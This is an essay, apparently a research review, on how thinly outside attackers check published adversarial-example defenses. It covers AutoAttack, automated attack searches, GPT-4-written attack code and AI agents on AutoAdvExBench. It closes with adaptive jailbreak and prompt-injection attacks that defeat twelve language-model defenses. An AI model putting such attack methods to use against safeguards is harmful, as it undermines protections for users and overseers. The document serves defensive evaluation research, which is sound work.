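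RobustBench keeps a broken defense's entry and lists its lower robust accuracy, a correction that the defense paper lacks. But its designers excluded defenses that generally have no usable gradient, that behave randomly, or that run a search each time they classify an image, because a fixed set of attacks is unreliable against these. Those rules exclude thermometer encoding, the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, and Defense-GAN. The restriction is sensible, but readers can't look up the most famous broken defenses there and see that they failed.

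### Building on a broken idea

Some defenses use an earlier defense as a component. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guide that many defenses built on work that attackers had already completely broken. They recommend reading the attack papers as well as the defense papers, because an attack that beat a similar defense will probably beat the new one. They also report that existing attacks have defeated "an unfortunately large number of defenses" without modification, so those defenders could have found the problem by running someone else's code.

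Knowing about the earlier failure doesn't always prevent a repeat. In his 2020 post on whether defenses were improving, Carlini described newer papers with the same flaw as the ICLR 2018 defenses, gradient masking. It worried him most that these papers discussed the flaw explicitly and argued at length that their own results had another cause, and he wrote that they were wrong in every case.

Papers like these would do well on the second measure. They cite the break, describe it correctly and warn against the mistake, but then repeat it. Even a field with an $M$ of 100% could therefore keep publishing defenses that fail for a familiar reason. Readers still have to check whether the authors tried the attack, because a citation shows only that they knew about it.

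### InstaHide after the attack

InstaHide, the privacy scheme that won a Bell Labs prize after Carlini's team broke it, kept its reputation for some time. Luo, Xiao and colleagues began the abstract of *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2022) by calling it "a state-of-the-art mechanism for protecting private training images", then reported in the next sentence that Carlini's team had reconstructed private images from its output.

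Those two sentences are less contradictory than they sound. "State of the art" can mean the best available method of its type, even if that method is insecure. The phrase also suits authors who are about to attack the scheme, because an attack on an important target is easier to publish. Someone who reads only the first sentence would still get the wrong idea.

Luo and colleagues had good reason to return to InstaHide, since they found that data augmentation easily stopped Carlini's earlier attack. Augmentation is a routine step in which a program makes altered copies of each training image, for example by shifting or rotating it. The attack depended on the private image staying the same from one disguised picture to the next, and augmentation changes it each time.

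That left open whether augmentation had repaired the scheme, and they showed that it had not. Their attack first uses a neural network to find disguised pictures that probably share a private image. A second network then merges those pictures and removes the noise, accounting for the changes augmentation made. They report that this recovered private images despite the augmentation. Their paper cites a broken scheme and rules out an obvious repair that someone else might have trusted.

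On their website's page for the public challenge, Huang and colleagues, who designed the defense, list three successful attacks from November and December 2020, with running times and scores. The score compares a recovered picture with the private image it resembles more, and a perfect match would score 1. The attack on the random number generator, which they attribute in a note to the software bug, scored 0.98. Two versions of the other attack scored 0.90 and 0.79. They also thank Carlini for his help.

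This is more than most defenders have done, since anyone who scrolls down the page will see that the challenge was broken. But the page still describes InstaHide as a "practical" way to encrypt images for "privacy-sensitive" training, and as very efficient, with little loss of accuracy. It has no warning against using InstaHide for private data. It also includes a request that users cite the original paper, with a reference ready to copy. That reference leaves out the attack papers, so users who follow the instructions will cite InstaHide without citing the attacks on it.

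### Failed replications and retractions elsewhere

Psychologists and economists have measured how citations to a well-known result change when it fails. Their closest equivalent to a break is a failed replication, in which other researchers repeat an experiment and do not find the original effect.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) draws on three large replication projects covering psychology, economics and social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that succeeded, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure, and this share is the same quantity as $M$.

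In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced citations to the original by an average of 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

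Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) studied four psychology findings that large, multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. They separated favorable citations from unfavorable ones, unlike the main counts in the other two studies. After the replications, favorable citations fell slightly and unfavorable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original finding ignored the replication. About half of the articles that cited both and still favored the original gave a reason.

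Retraction is a stronger signal than a failed replication, because a journal or the authors have formally withdrawn the paper, but it does not stop citations either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* confirmed 24 later citations to retracted papers by reading them. None of them mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. The paper does not claim that these cases are typical.

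The same paper also suggests how counting citations to broken defenses could mislead. It reports 2,210 later citations to a set of retracted papers, with an average of 5.6 each but a median of 1. A single paper received 637 of them, more than a quarter. Defensive distillation may well be a similar outlier among defenses, so even a perfect count of its citations would reveal little about a defense that few people cited.

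There are good reasons to expect machine learning to do better than psychology. A failed replication is a statistical result, and defenders of the original can argue that the new experiment used different participants or procedures. A break produces adversarial examples that anyone with the model can check. The ICLR 2018 defenses also failed before they were presented, whereas the psychology papers had circulated for about seven years before the 2015 replications, long enough for other researchers to get used to citing them.

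One machine learning study, *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), looks more encouraging. It found that citations were either unrelated to whether a paper replicated or somewhat higher for papers that did. In machine learning, sharing code and citing other work thoroughly were also associated with more citations.

We can learn little about defenses from that finding, however, because a broken defense's published results can replicate perfectly. The attackers reproduced the results of the patch-rebuilding defense and the honeypot detector before breaking them. The original experiments had used attacks that were too weak.

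## How much of the field a few attackers can check

A later paper can mention a break only if somebody has tested the defense, and most published defenses have probably never been tested by anyone outside the original team. Researchers have published papers on adversarial examples much faster than attackers have checked them. No complete register of defenses or tests exists, so any comparison relies on rough counts made for other purposes.

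### Counting the papers

Carlini (2019) estimated in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that several hundred papers had proposed defenses in the previous few years. By the end of 2019, his teams had tested 26 defenses by hand, according to the tally of his papers, and the other attackers named earlier had broken four or five more. If "several hundred" means 300, outsiders had checked about one defense in ten. The true share may have been higher, because attackers rarely publish failed attacks.

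The literature has grown more than tenfold since then. In November 2019, a reading list by Carlini (2018) linked to an unfiltered list of over 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the longer list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. A research group at the university has continued it with a program that compares the words in each new arXiv paper with those in Carlini's entries. The group lists 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, or about eight a day.

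Both lists mix attacks with defenses, and the newer one covers much more than image classifiers. Its 226 papers for August 2026 include attacks on robots and a paper on website firewalls.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted 8,984 English-language articles across all of adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, and put these at 27% of the world total. That implies about 33,000 articles worldwide, but nobody knows how many of them proposed defenses. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the topic as a new addition, so there are no earlier editions to check the figure against.

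In the same data, annual output over those six years grew by 105% in China and 395% in India, and fell by 9% in the United States. Of the ten organizations with the most articles, nine are in China and one is in Singapore. None of the five institutions behind the three large multi-defense studies is among them. Attackers who hear about new defenses through colleagues may therefore miss many of them. Researchers in China and India may also test one another's defenses in papers that the surveys used earlier did not cite.

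Carlini has spent less of his time on breaking defenses. Of the 44 defenses in his tally, he and his coauthors broke 38 by the end of 2020 and only six in the next four years. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host counted 21 papers by Carlini in 2024. Carlini replied that perhaps two of them were about breaking particular defenses.

### The hours needed for one year's defenses

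Nobody needs to test every preprint. A more modest goal would be to check each defense that a leading machine learning conference accepts. In his 2020 post on whether defenses were improving, Carlini estimated that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 defense papers, which comes to between 150 and 300 a year. He gave no acceptance rate, so suppose that the conferences accepted one in five. The expert time needed is

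$$
H=s\times r\times h,
$$

where $s$ is the number of defenses submitted, $r$ is the share accepted and $h$ is the number of hours per defense. For a low value of $h$, we can use the two and a half hours of Carlini's recorded session. For a high value, we can use 98 hours, the upper limit worked out earlier for the study of thirteen defenses.

| Defenses accepted in a year | At 2.5 hours each | At 98 hours each |
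|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 hours (about two weeks for one person) | 2,940 hours (about a year and a half) |
| 60 | 150 hours (about a month) | 5,880 hours (about three years) |

These figures are illustrative, and the true values probably lie between the two columns. At three working days per defense, one full-time expert could check 60 defenses in nine months. Even in the worst case, three or four people could do it. That is a tiny share of the effort that goes into writing the papers, and any large laboratory could staff it.

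The actual workload could be higher. Both hourly figures come from attacks that worked, and a defense that resists attack takes longer to check because the attacker has no obvious point at which to stop. *AutoAdvExBench* could reproduce the code for only 46 of 211 defense papers, and at that rate only about 13 of the 60 defenses here would run without extra work. Carlini's submission figures are also more than six years old, and the conferences may well receive more defenses now.

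The low figure also depends on having an expert attack a familiar kind of target. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini said that breaking Sabre took him "an hour or 2", because he could run through a long list of failures he had seen before and find the one that matched. The other 2024 paper he mentioned attacked models whose developers had tried to make them impossible to retrain for harmful purposes. He said the general lessons from image classifiers still applied, but many of the techniques were different, and his student coauthors had to do a lot of work to make the attacks succeed.

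Checking preprints as well would be a much larger job. If we apply the ratio of attack to defense papers that Zhang found in survey bibliographies, about 1,250 of the 2,806 papers on the Waseda list propose defenses. Testing them all would take one person about 1.6 years at the low figure for time per defense and 64 years at the high one.

### Why so few people do it

Most of the attackers in the earlier sections had salaries from a university or a company. They were volunteers only in that, as far as their papers show, nobody had hired them to check other people's defenses. Most of the benefit of their work went to others. Suppose an attacker spends 98 hours breaking a defense, and her paper saves 50 other researchers 10 hours each. The others save 500 hours in total, but she saves at most 10 hours of her own time, so she is at least 88 hours worse off unless credit or enjoyment makes up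 the difference. The record of prizes and reviews suggests that a paper that breaks a single defense earns little credit.

Carlini said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that he had broken so many defenses mostly because he enjoys it and gets to them before other people, who then do it less. If he is right, his speed may have kept others from learning the work, and his absence would affect the field more as a result.

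People who work for enjoyment also choose their own targets. Carlini wrote that the 2020 team picked defenses "that looked interesting". That is a sensible way to find new lessons, but the defenses it selects are not always the ones people use.

Outside checks matter more because authors and reviewers often miss failures before publication. One of three reasons Carlini gave for this is that good evaluation is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning, who aren't used to thinking like an attacker.

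Another is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Suppose a conference receives $n$ defenses, and each has a probability $q$ of going only to reviewers who cannot judge its evaluation. The probability that this happens to at least one defense is

$$
1-(1-q)^n .
$$

Even if $q$ is only 5%, the chance that no expert reads at least one of the defenses is 92% for 50 defenses and over 99% for 100. On average, no expert would read between two and five of them. Reviewers might still reject some of these for other reasons, but Carlini expected a few to be accepted "by pure luck".

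Carlini's last reason is that authors gain nothing by breaking their own defense, since no conference will publish the negative result. He thought authors with limited time had little reason to spend it on strong attacks that nobody required, and he did not accuse anyone of weakening a test on purpose. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he added that it's hard to spend months wanting an idea to work and then start wanting it to fail.

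Conferences also encourage claims that are too broad. According to Carlini, reviewers wanted a defense to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and rejected good papers that claimed less. He thought basically any paper making such broad claims was wrong. If he was right, reviewers were rejecting the defenses most likely to survive a test and adding to the attackers' workload.

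Reviewers are volunteers too. In his 2024 post about Sabre, Carlini sympathized with people who spend two months finishing their own paper and then receive a stack of others to review. He still thought that anyone who agrees to review must be able to do it properly.

### Dependence on one person's career

Even an enthusiastic volunteer needs an employer that lets him publish. Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025, after seven years at Google. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting permission to publish had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish his papers only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He then joined Anthropic for a planned year.

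He had also considered founding a security nonprofit, and several potential funders were interested. He chose Anthropic partly because he could leave easily, whereas he would have had to stay at a nonprofit for at least two or three years. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. He didn't say whether the nonprofit would have tested published defenses, but it might have given such work a more permanent institutional base.

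In 2026 he has worked mainly on what AI models can do to ordinary software. In February, according to the software blogger Simon Willison, he wrote about using several copies of Claude to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. In March he showed security researchers how he had used Anthropic's models to find and exploit bugs in the Linux operating system and in Ghost, a web-publishing program. He had never found a bug in either before. Two days later he advised his colleagues to hold off on releasing Mythos, the company's new model, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. In June, after the White House restricted access to two Anthropic models, the company sent him to Washington to help explain their safeguards.

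He was therefore still working for Anthropic after his planned year had ended. Neither account mentions any new work on defenses for image classifiers. ML Anthology lists *AutoAdvExBench* among his 2025 papers, so he had not dropped the subject entirely. The decline began before his move, since most of his breaks date from 2020 or earlier.

Relying on one person is risky, though others can sometimes take over easily. Carlini's list of adversarial example papers stopped being updated, and a university group revived it within a year. Even the new list depends on his judgment, because the program that selects its papers was trained on his entries. Attacking the defenses in those papers is also much harder to automate than collecting the papers.

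### The case for relying on volunteers

A few breaks can help a whole field if other researchers learn from them. Tramer and colleagues wrote that earlier evaluation papers had mainly shown that defenses failed, whereas theirs aimed to explain how to design the attacks. If a hundred defenders learn to test their own work properly, the effort spent on the paper's thirteen breaks was worthwhile.

Researchers have only partly learned this lesson. In 2020 Carlini found that most defenders now attacked their own defenses, but did so badly. By 2024 he and his coauthors had published several guides to testing, including one meant to help reviewers, but the IEEE symposium still accepted the Sabre defense.

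A second argument is that most papers are not worth an expert's time. Carlini was not worried about flawed preprints that no conference accepts, and reviewers can reject some bad papers without an expert's help. For example, the 2023 symposium defense with the impossible pixel limit also supposedly withstood an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture. Carlini pointed out that almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area. An attacker could erase the digit and draw another, and a reviewer could see this just by looking at the pictures.

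Carlini compared claims of remarkable results for a defense to a proof that P = NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. He knows little of the theory, but he would know to call in an expert if he had to review such a proof. Reviewers could do the same for these defenses, which would save experts' time for the papers that need it.

Cryptography offers a better argument for being selective. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini said that nobody has proved AES, a widely used cipher, secure against every attack. People trust it because the best cryptographers spent about 25 years trying to break it and failed. In adversarial machine learning, a small number of attackers have instead spread their effort across a huge number of designs. If they concentrated on a few defenses, each would have much stronger evidence behind it. Adversarial training, which survived the 2018 study,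 is an obvious candidate. Carlini cautioned that this approach may not work as well for machine learning models because, unlike ciphers, they have to be useful as well as resist attack.

Many more people can now do the work, which is the most direct reply to fears about capacity. Carlini wrote in 2024 that "hundreds, if not thousands" of people were completely capable of breaking these defenses, and he was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. In the later interview, he said he no longer thought he was uniquely talented at it, and that getting good at attacks mostly took practice and discipline. If 300 people each tested one defense every five years, they could cover all 60 in the larger estimate above.

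He did not explain how he got those numbers, and someone who finds the work easy may overestimate how many others can do it. Even if he is right, the 300 people would need a reason to take their turn.

### The dinner offer

In his 2024 post, Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next adversarial example defense at a top security conference (the IEEE symposium, USENIX Security, CCS or NDSS) and sent him the attack before he had posted his own. He excluded machine learning conferences, including the three in the estimate above (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), because they accept "too many of those" defenses.

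He asked people not to rush, and said he would probably still pay for a good paper that came out after his. His offer of a $150 dinner for three days of work came to about $6 an hour, so he was presumably counting on people who would enjoy the challenge or the company.

By March 2026 he had not added a winner to the post. He had never promised to announce one, and the offer depended on one of the four conferences accepting a suitable defense, so this is only weak evidence that nobody claimed the dinner.

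## Whether software and AI agents can do the checking

Software can relieve the shortage of attackers only if it can do the work that takes expertise. Tramer and colleagues wrote in February 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they examined. The following month, two researchers at the University of Tübingen released a program that needed no tuning for individual defenses. Using it, they measured lower robust accuracy than previously reported for nearly every model they tested.

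### A fixed set of attacks

That program was AutoAttack, the bundle of four attacks mentioned earlier. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even defenders who tried to follow published advice got their evaluations wrong, and blamed the need to choose new settings for every defense. The usual many-step attack requires choosing a step size and a measure of error to increase, and a bad choice of either can make a weak defense look strong.

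AutoAttack replaces the choice of step size with a rule. It starts with large steps, checks its progress at set points, and halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have helped. One of the four attacks keeps the standard measure of error, and another uses a version of a new one:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.
$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, $y$ is the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the measure is −3/6, or −0.5. If a defense multiplies every score by 100, its decisions and this measure stay the same. The standard measure turns scores into probabilities, and after the multiplication the correct label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack has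 no gradient to follow. One published model kept 79.67% accuracy under the attack with the standard measure and 41.16% with the new one.

One of the remaining two attacks looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the other makes random changes without using the gradient. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models with no random component, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. For the other, its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, including eight where it was more than 30, but the median across the 46 models in the main results was about 4 points.

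These figures supply part of the comparison missing from Carlini's remark that he had coauthored more attacks than everyone else combined. Six of those 46 models lost more than half of their claimed robust accuracy, and five of the nine results for randomized models showed a drop that large. The eleven results come from eight papers, including the one on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that Carlini's team also broke. If only drops of that size count as breaks, eight papers are too few to overturn his claim, although later runs on other models may have added more.

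AutoAttack handles some designs badly. The user has to specify whether a defense uses randomness. If it does, AutoAttack averages the gradient over 20 computations and leaves out one of its four attacks. Components without a usable gradient are a bigger problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tested two of AutoAttack's attacks against a defense that compresses each image before classifying it. Neither attack could work through the compression, so the researchers attacked the undefended model and tried the resulting images on the defense. The defense kept 51% accuracy against one attack and 70% against the other. An attack adapted to the compression reduced accuracy to 1%.

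People also had to collect the models. Croce and Hein asked authors for some of them and retrained others from released code, and several authors didn't reply or had nothing to send. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense but did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### Searching for an adaptive attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate the work of adapting an attack to a defense. They noticed that experts kept reusing the same techniques, and sorted these into attack algorithms, measures of error, and ways of altering a defended model to make it easier to attack. Their program searches for a combination that suits a given defense. It tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one candidate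 is left. It then starts again on the images on which that attack failed.

The search produced robust accuracies 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's on ten of 24 defended models, and about the same on the other 14. The large reductions were on unusual designs. For five leading adversarially trained models, the two programs differed by less than 0.1 points. This is mildly good news for adversarial training, but Yao and colleagues note that the search may have lacked the techniques needed to find stronger attacks.

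They also compared the search with three hand-designed attacks that they had left out of its library. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

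In the first two rows, the search came close to the experts' results without having their attacks to copy. In the third, Yao and colleagues let it combine eight attacks instead of the usual three, and it did better than the attacks Stutz and colleagues had run on their own defense.

A search can also stop too soon. With a smaller limit on pixel changes, the k-Winners-Take-All model in the first row kept 63.56% accuracy under the default time allowance. When Yao and colleagues allowed at least ten times as long per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%, and the resulting attack took 38 hours on one graphics card. Someone still had to suspect that a longer search would find a stronger attack.

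Whether this refutes Tramer and colleagues depends on what counts as automating an attack. The program assembled its attacks from techniques experts had already invented, some of them for the thirteen-defense study. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that new kinds of attack will still need experts. But Carlini complained in 2020 that new defenses kept failing for old reasons, and a search through old techniques may be enough to break those defenses. Tramer and colleagues' 2020 claim looks too strong if it means that every defense needs a person to design the attack.

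People still had to build the library and supply a working model in a form the program could analyze. They also had to set the limit on pixel changes, because the program attacks whatever claim someone gives it.

### Tests that catch a weak evaluation

A reviewer can reject a mathematical proof by pointing to an error in it, without proving the theorem false. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) wanted to apply the same rule to defenses. Critics had usually needed a working attack to convince others that a defense was weak. Zimmermann and colleagues offered a way to show that the defenders' own attack was too weak to support their claim.

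Their test plants adversarial examples and checks whether the defenders' attack can find them. For each test image, it generates some copies with changes well inside the allowed range and others with changes at its edge. It then retrains only the defended network's last layer to tell the two groups apart. This makes every copy at the edge an adversarial example by construction, so a competent attack should succeed on nearly every image, and the pass mark is 95%.

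Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two after the test raised suspicion. For one of these two, the defenders' attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. Their code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed that and allowed more steps, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense was a detector, which the defenders had never targeted in their own attack. Its robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

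Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the defenders ran it with the wrong label, so it corrected some of the mistakes the model was already making. The test could not reveal this error because the retrained model makes no mistakes on unmodified images. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

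All thirteen evaluations were flawed, and the test caught eleven of them. This result measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it would wrongly flag a good one. Four stronger attacks that did break their targets also scored below the pass mark, including the one on the honeypot defense. Zimmermann and colleagues took the honeypot score as a hint that someone could find an even better attack on that defense.

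Pintor and colleagues instead monitored the attack while it ran. They defined six warning signs, such as a missing gradient or an attack that is still making progress when it stops. One sign exposed a fault in many attack programs, which return the last image they tried even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the standard many-step attack of the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples, so some defenders had probably published inflated robustness figures because of it.

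They used the signs to repair the evaluations of seven defenses, testing each on 100 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 95% in the original evaluations and from 0% to 9% under the repaired attacks. An undefended model and an adversarially trained one set off no warnings.

The results for six more recent models are harder to interpret. All six set off the sixth sign, meaning the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how far it could change the image. Pintor and colleagues called these evaluations unreliable. Yao and colleagues had searched for better attacks on several of the same defenses. They found that the detector by Stutz and colleagues was far weaker than AutoAttack had suggested (see the table above), but for a model by Yair Carmon and colleagues, their search lowered AutoAttack's figure only from 59.53% to 59.51%. The sixth sign can therefore appear even when the original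 figure is roughly right.

Both kinds of test leave the repair to a person. Zimmermann and colleagues had to adjust the difficulty of their test and fit it to the structure of each defense. Pintor and colleagues could automate some fixes, such as returning the best image instead of the last, but found it hard to automate the choice of a new goal for the attack, which is much of what Tramer and colleagues meant by adapting.

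The tests could still save experts a good deal of time, because defenders can run them before submitting a paper. But the field still depends on its best-known attacker, Carlini, who is an author of both papers. Tramer and Brendel are also authors of the first.

### GPT-4 as a programmer

Language models can also take over writing the code. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way to break AI-Guardian, the defense from the 2023 IEEE symposium that supposedly survived an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture. AI-Guardian covers part of each image with a secret pattern and secretly reassigns the labels. Anyone may study the underlying model, but the pattern and the new labels are supposed to stay on the owner's server.

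Carlini worked out how an attacker could recover the secrets by sending images to the defended model and studying its outputs. He described each stage in ordinary English, and GPT-4 wrote the code for it. The attack cut AI-Guardian's robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%, and AI-Guardian's creators acknowledged that the attack worked. Carlini also trained 100 small models with different secrets for each stage and recovered every secret.

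The published transcript also shows Carlini's false starts. He asked for an improvement that didn't help, and he tried to recover one secret before he had another that he needed. The code ran correctly in both cases, and he blamed his own ideas for the failures. He also fixed some simple bugs by hand.

GPT-4 typically produced code in under a minute, but Carlini had no doubt that he would have finished sooner by writing the attack himself. He had already broken dozens of defenses, so his experience is weak evidence of how much time GPT-4 would save a beginner, though a beginner could not have supplied the ideas for the attack.

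Carlini compared using GPT-4 with advising the four undergraduates on his detector paper, whose experiments he had also directed without writing code. The students had to read the literature first, whereas GPT-4 could already implement the common attacks. But the students learned from corrections, while he had to correct the same kinds of error in GPT-4's code repeatedly. When his instructions were unclear, GPT-4 produced the wrong program instead of a clarifying question. He warned that this was one person's experience of each.

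He chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure", and he wrote that breaking it needed no new ideas. The experiment shows that in 2023 a language model could do the programming for a break. A human still had to read the claim, spot the impossible figures, design the attack and confirm the result with the authors.

### AI agents and real research code

*AutoAdvExBench* tests AI agents without a human directing them. Each agent receives a defense's code, and optionally the paper, and must produce 1,000 altered images that stay within a stated limit on pixel changes. Carlini and Tramer are among the benchmark's five authors.

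They started with 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years. Software narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose defenses. This is probably the best available estimate of how many defense papers exist, although the filter was deliberately loose and included papers that didn't belong. The 44 defenses in Carlini's tally would be fewer than 3% of that number.

From there the team worked by hand, and most of the 211 papers' programs still failed after a few hours' effort, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. If we assume three hours per paper, the team spent 633 hours getting the code for 46 papers to work, or about 14 hours per success. An agent's attempt then cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. At that price, attacking the 60 defenses a year in the earlier estimate would cost at most about $225, so human preparation would be by far the larger expense.

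The headline score counts an attack as successful if the defense's robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy:

$$
\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}_j<\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CA}_j .
$$

A program can check whether an attack reduces a model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy, but that threshold does not define a break. One adversarially trained model in Croce and Hein's results had 78.91% clean accuracy and a claimed robust accuracy of only 37.40%. An attack that merely confirmed the claim would count as a success, because 37.40% is already below half the clean accuracy, about 39.5%. Conversely, if a defense had 90% clean accuracy and claimed 80% robust accuracy, an attack that reduced accuracy to 50% would refute the claim but would not count as a success.

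*AutoAdvExBench* warns that a successful attack on the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against a defense, because the researchers may have run a simplified version of it or used poor settings. A person would still have to check what the defenders had claimed.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built a specialized agent that worked in four stages: running the defense in a usable form, obtaining a gradient, carrying out a one-step attack, and extending that attack to many steps. The table shows how many defenses each language model got through at each stage, out of 51 implementations of real research code.

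| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the defense | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Obtained a gradient | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Half of the best agent's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this old version didn't have.

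The later failures were in the part of the work that needs an expert. Sometimes the agent obtained a gradient that did not lead it to an adversarial example, a problem called gradient masking. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that when this happened, the agent never found the right fix. On this point, the results from early 2025 agents support what Tramer and colleagues said in 2020.

Agents did much better on simplified code. The benchmark includes 24 defenses from a self-study course by Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, who had rewritten published methods to be easy to analyze. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these (75%) but only about 13% of the real implementations (*AutoAdvExBench* gives the count as six in one place and nine in another). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the simplified defenses (54%) and 11 of the real ones (about 21%). Testing only on the simplified set would therefore have favored the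 agent that did worse on real implementations.

These scores date from March 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five in the table, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Old libraries and messy code, which stopped the most attempts, are also ordinary programming problems, and general progress in coding should help with them.

A high score from a newer model would need careful interpretation, however, because some of the defenses have published breaks that the model may have seen in training. The researchers thought this mattered little in 2025, because scores were low and barely rose even when they gave the agent the attack paper. A more capable agent might make much better use of that paper. A convincing test would use new defenses that nobody has broken, and a person would then check each result against the original claim.

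Agents have since begun to design attacks as well as carry them out. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents produced attacks on language models without human help that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it calls for such automated research to become the minimum standard for testing defenses. People still choose the targets and decide what counts as success, and they often build the automated attacks too. The contributions list in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defenses for language models, names a different researcher for each of its three automated attacks and two more who organized the human attackers.

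## Paid testers, competitions and laboratory teams

Language models have brought prize money and thousands of new testers into work that a few researchers used to do. Developers try to protect these models from two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safety training. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads. People can attempt both by typing ordinary sentences, so companies can recruit testers who could not have attacked an image classifier.

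### Fourteen authors and twelve defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, is the closest successor to the large studies of image defenses. Only two of its fourteen authors, Carlini and Tramer, also worked on those studies. Nine of the fourteen worked for companies that sell language models: six at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Carlini, at Anthropic. Of the other five, two came from HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming contests, two from universities and one from the company AI Sequrity.

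Some of the new paper's authors knew the targeted defenses well. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written StruQ, one of the twelve defenses, and Sander Schulhoff had written the guide that the paper cites for another defense. David Wagner, who broke image defenses with Carlini, had co-written StruQ and a second defense, MetaSecAlign, but he did not co-write the new paper.

Of the twelve defenses, three add wording to the model's instructions, three retrain the model on known attacks, four screen text with a separate filter, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The reported success rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, was 2%, but the new attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ and another retrained model, Circuit Breakers, failed in every case the team tried.

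The team tested most of the other defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools to do office and travel tasks. It first ran the benchmark's ready-made attack, then an automated search that adapted to each defense. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, ready-made attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
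|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

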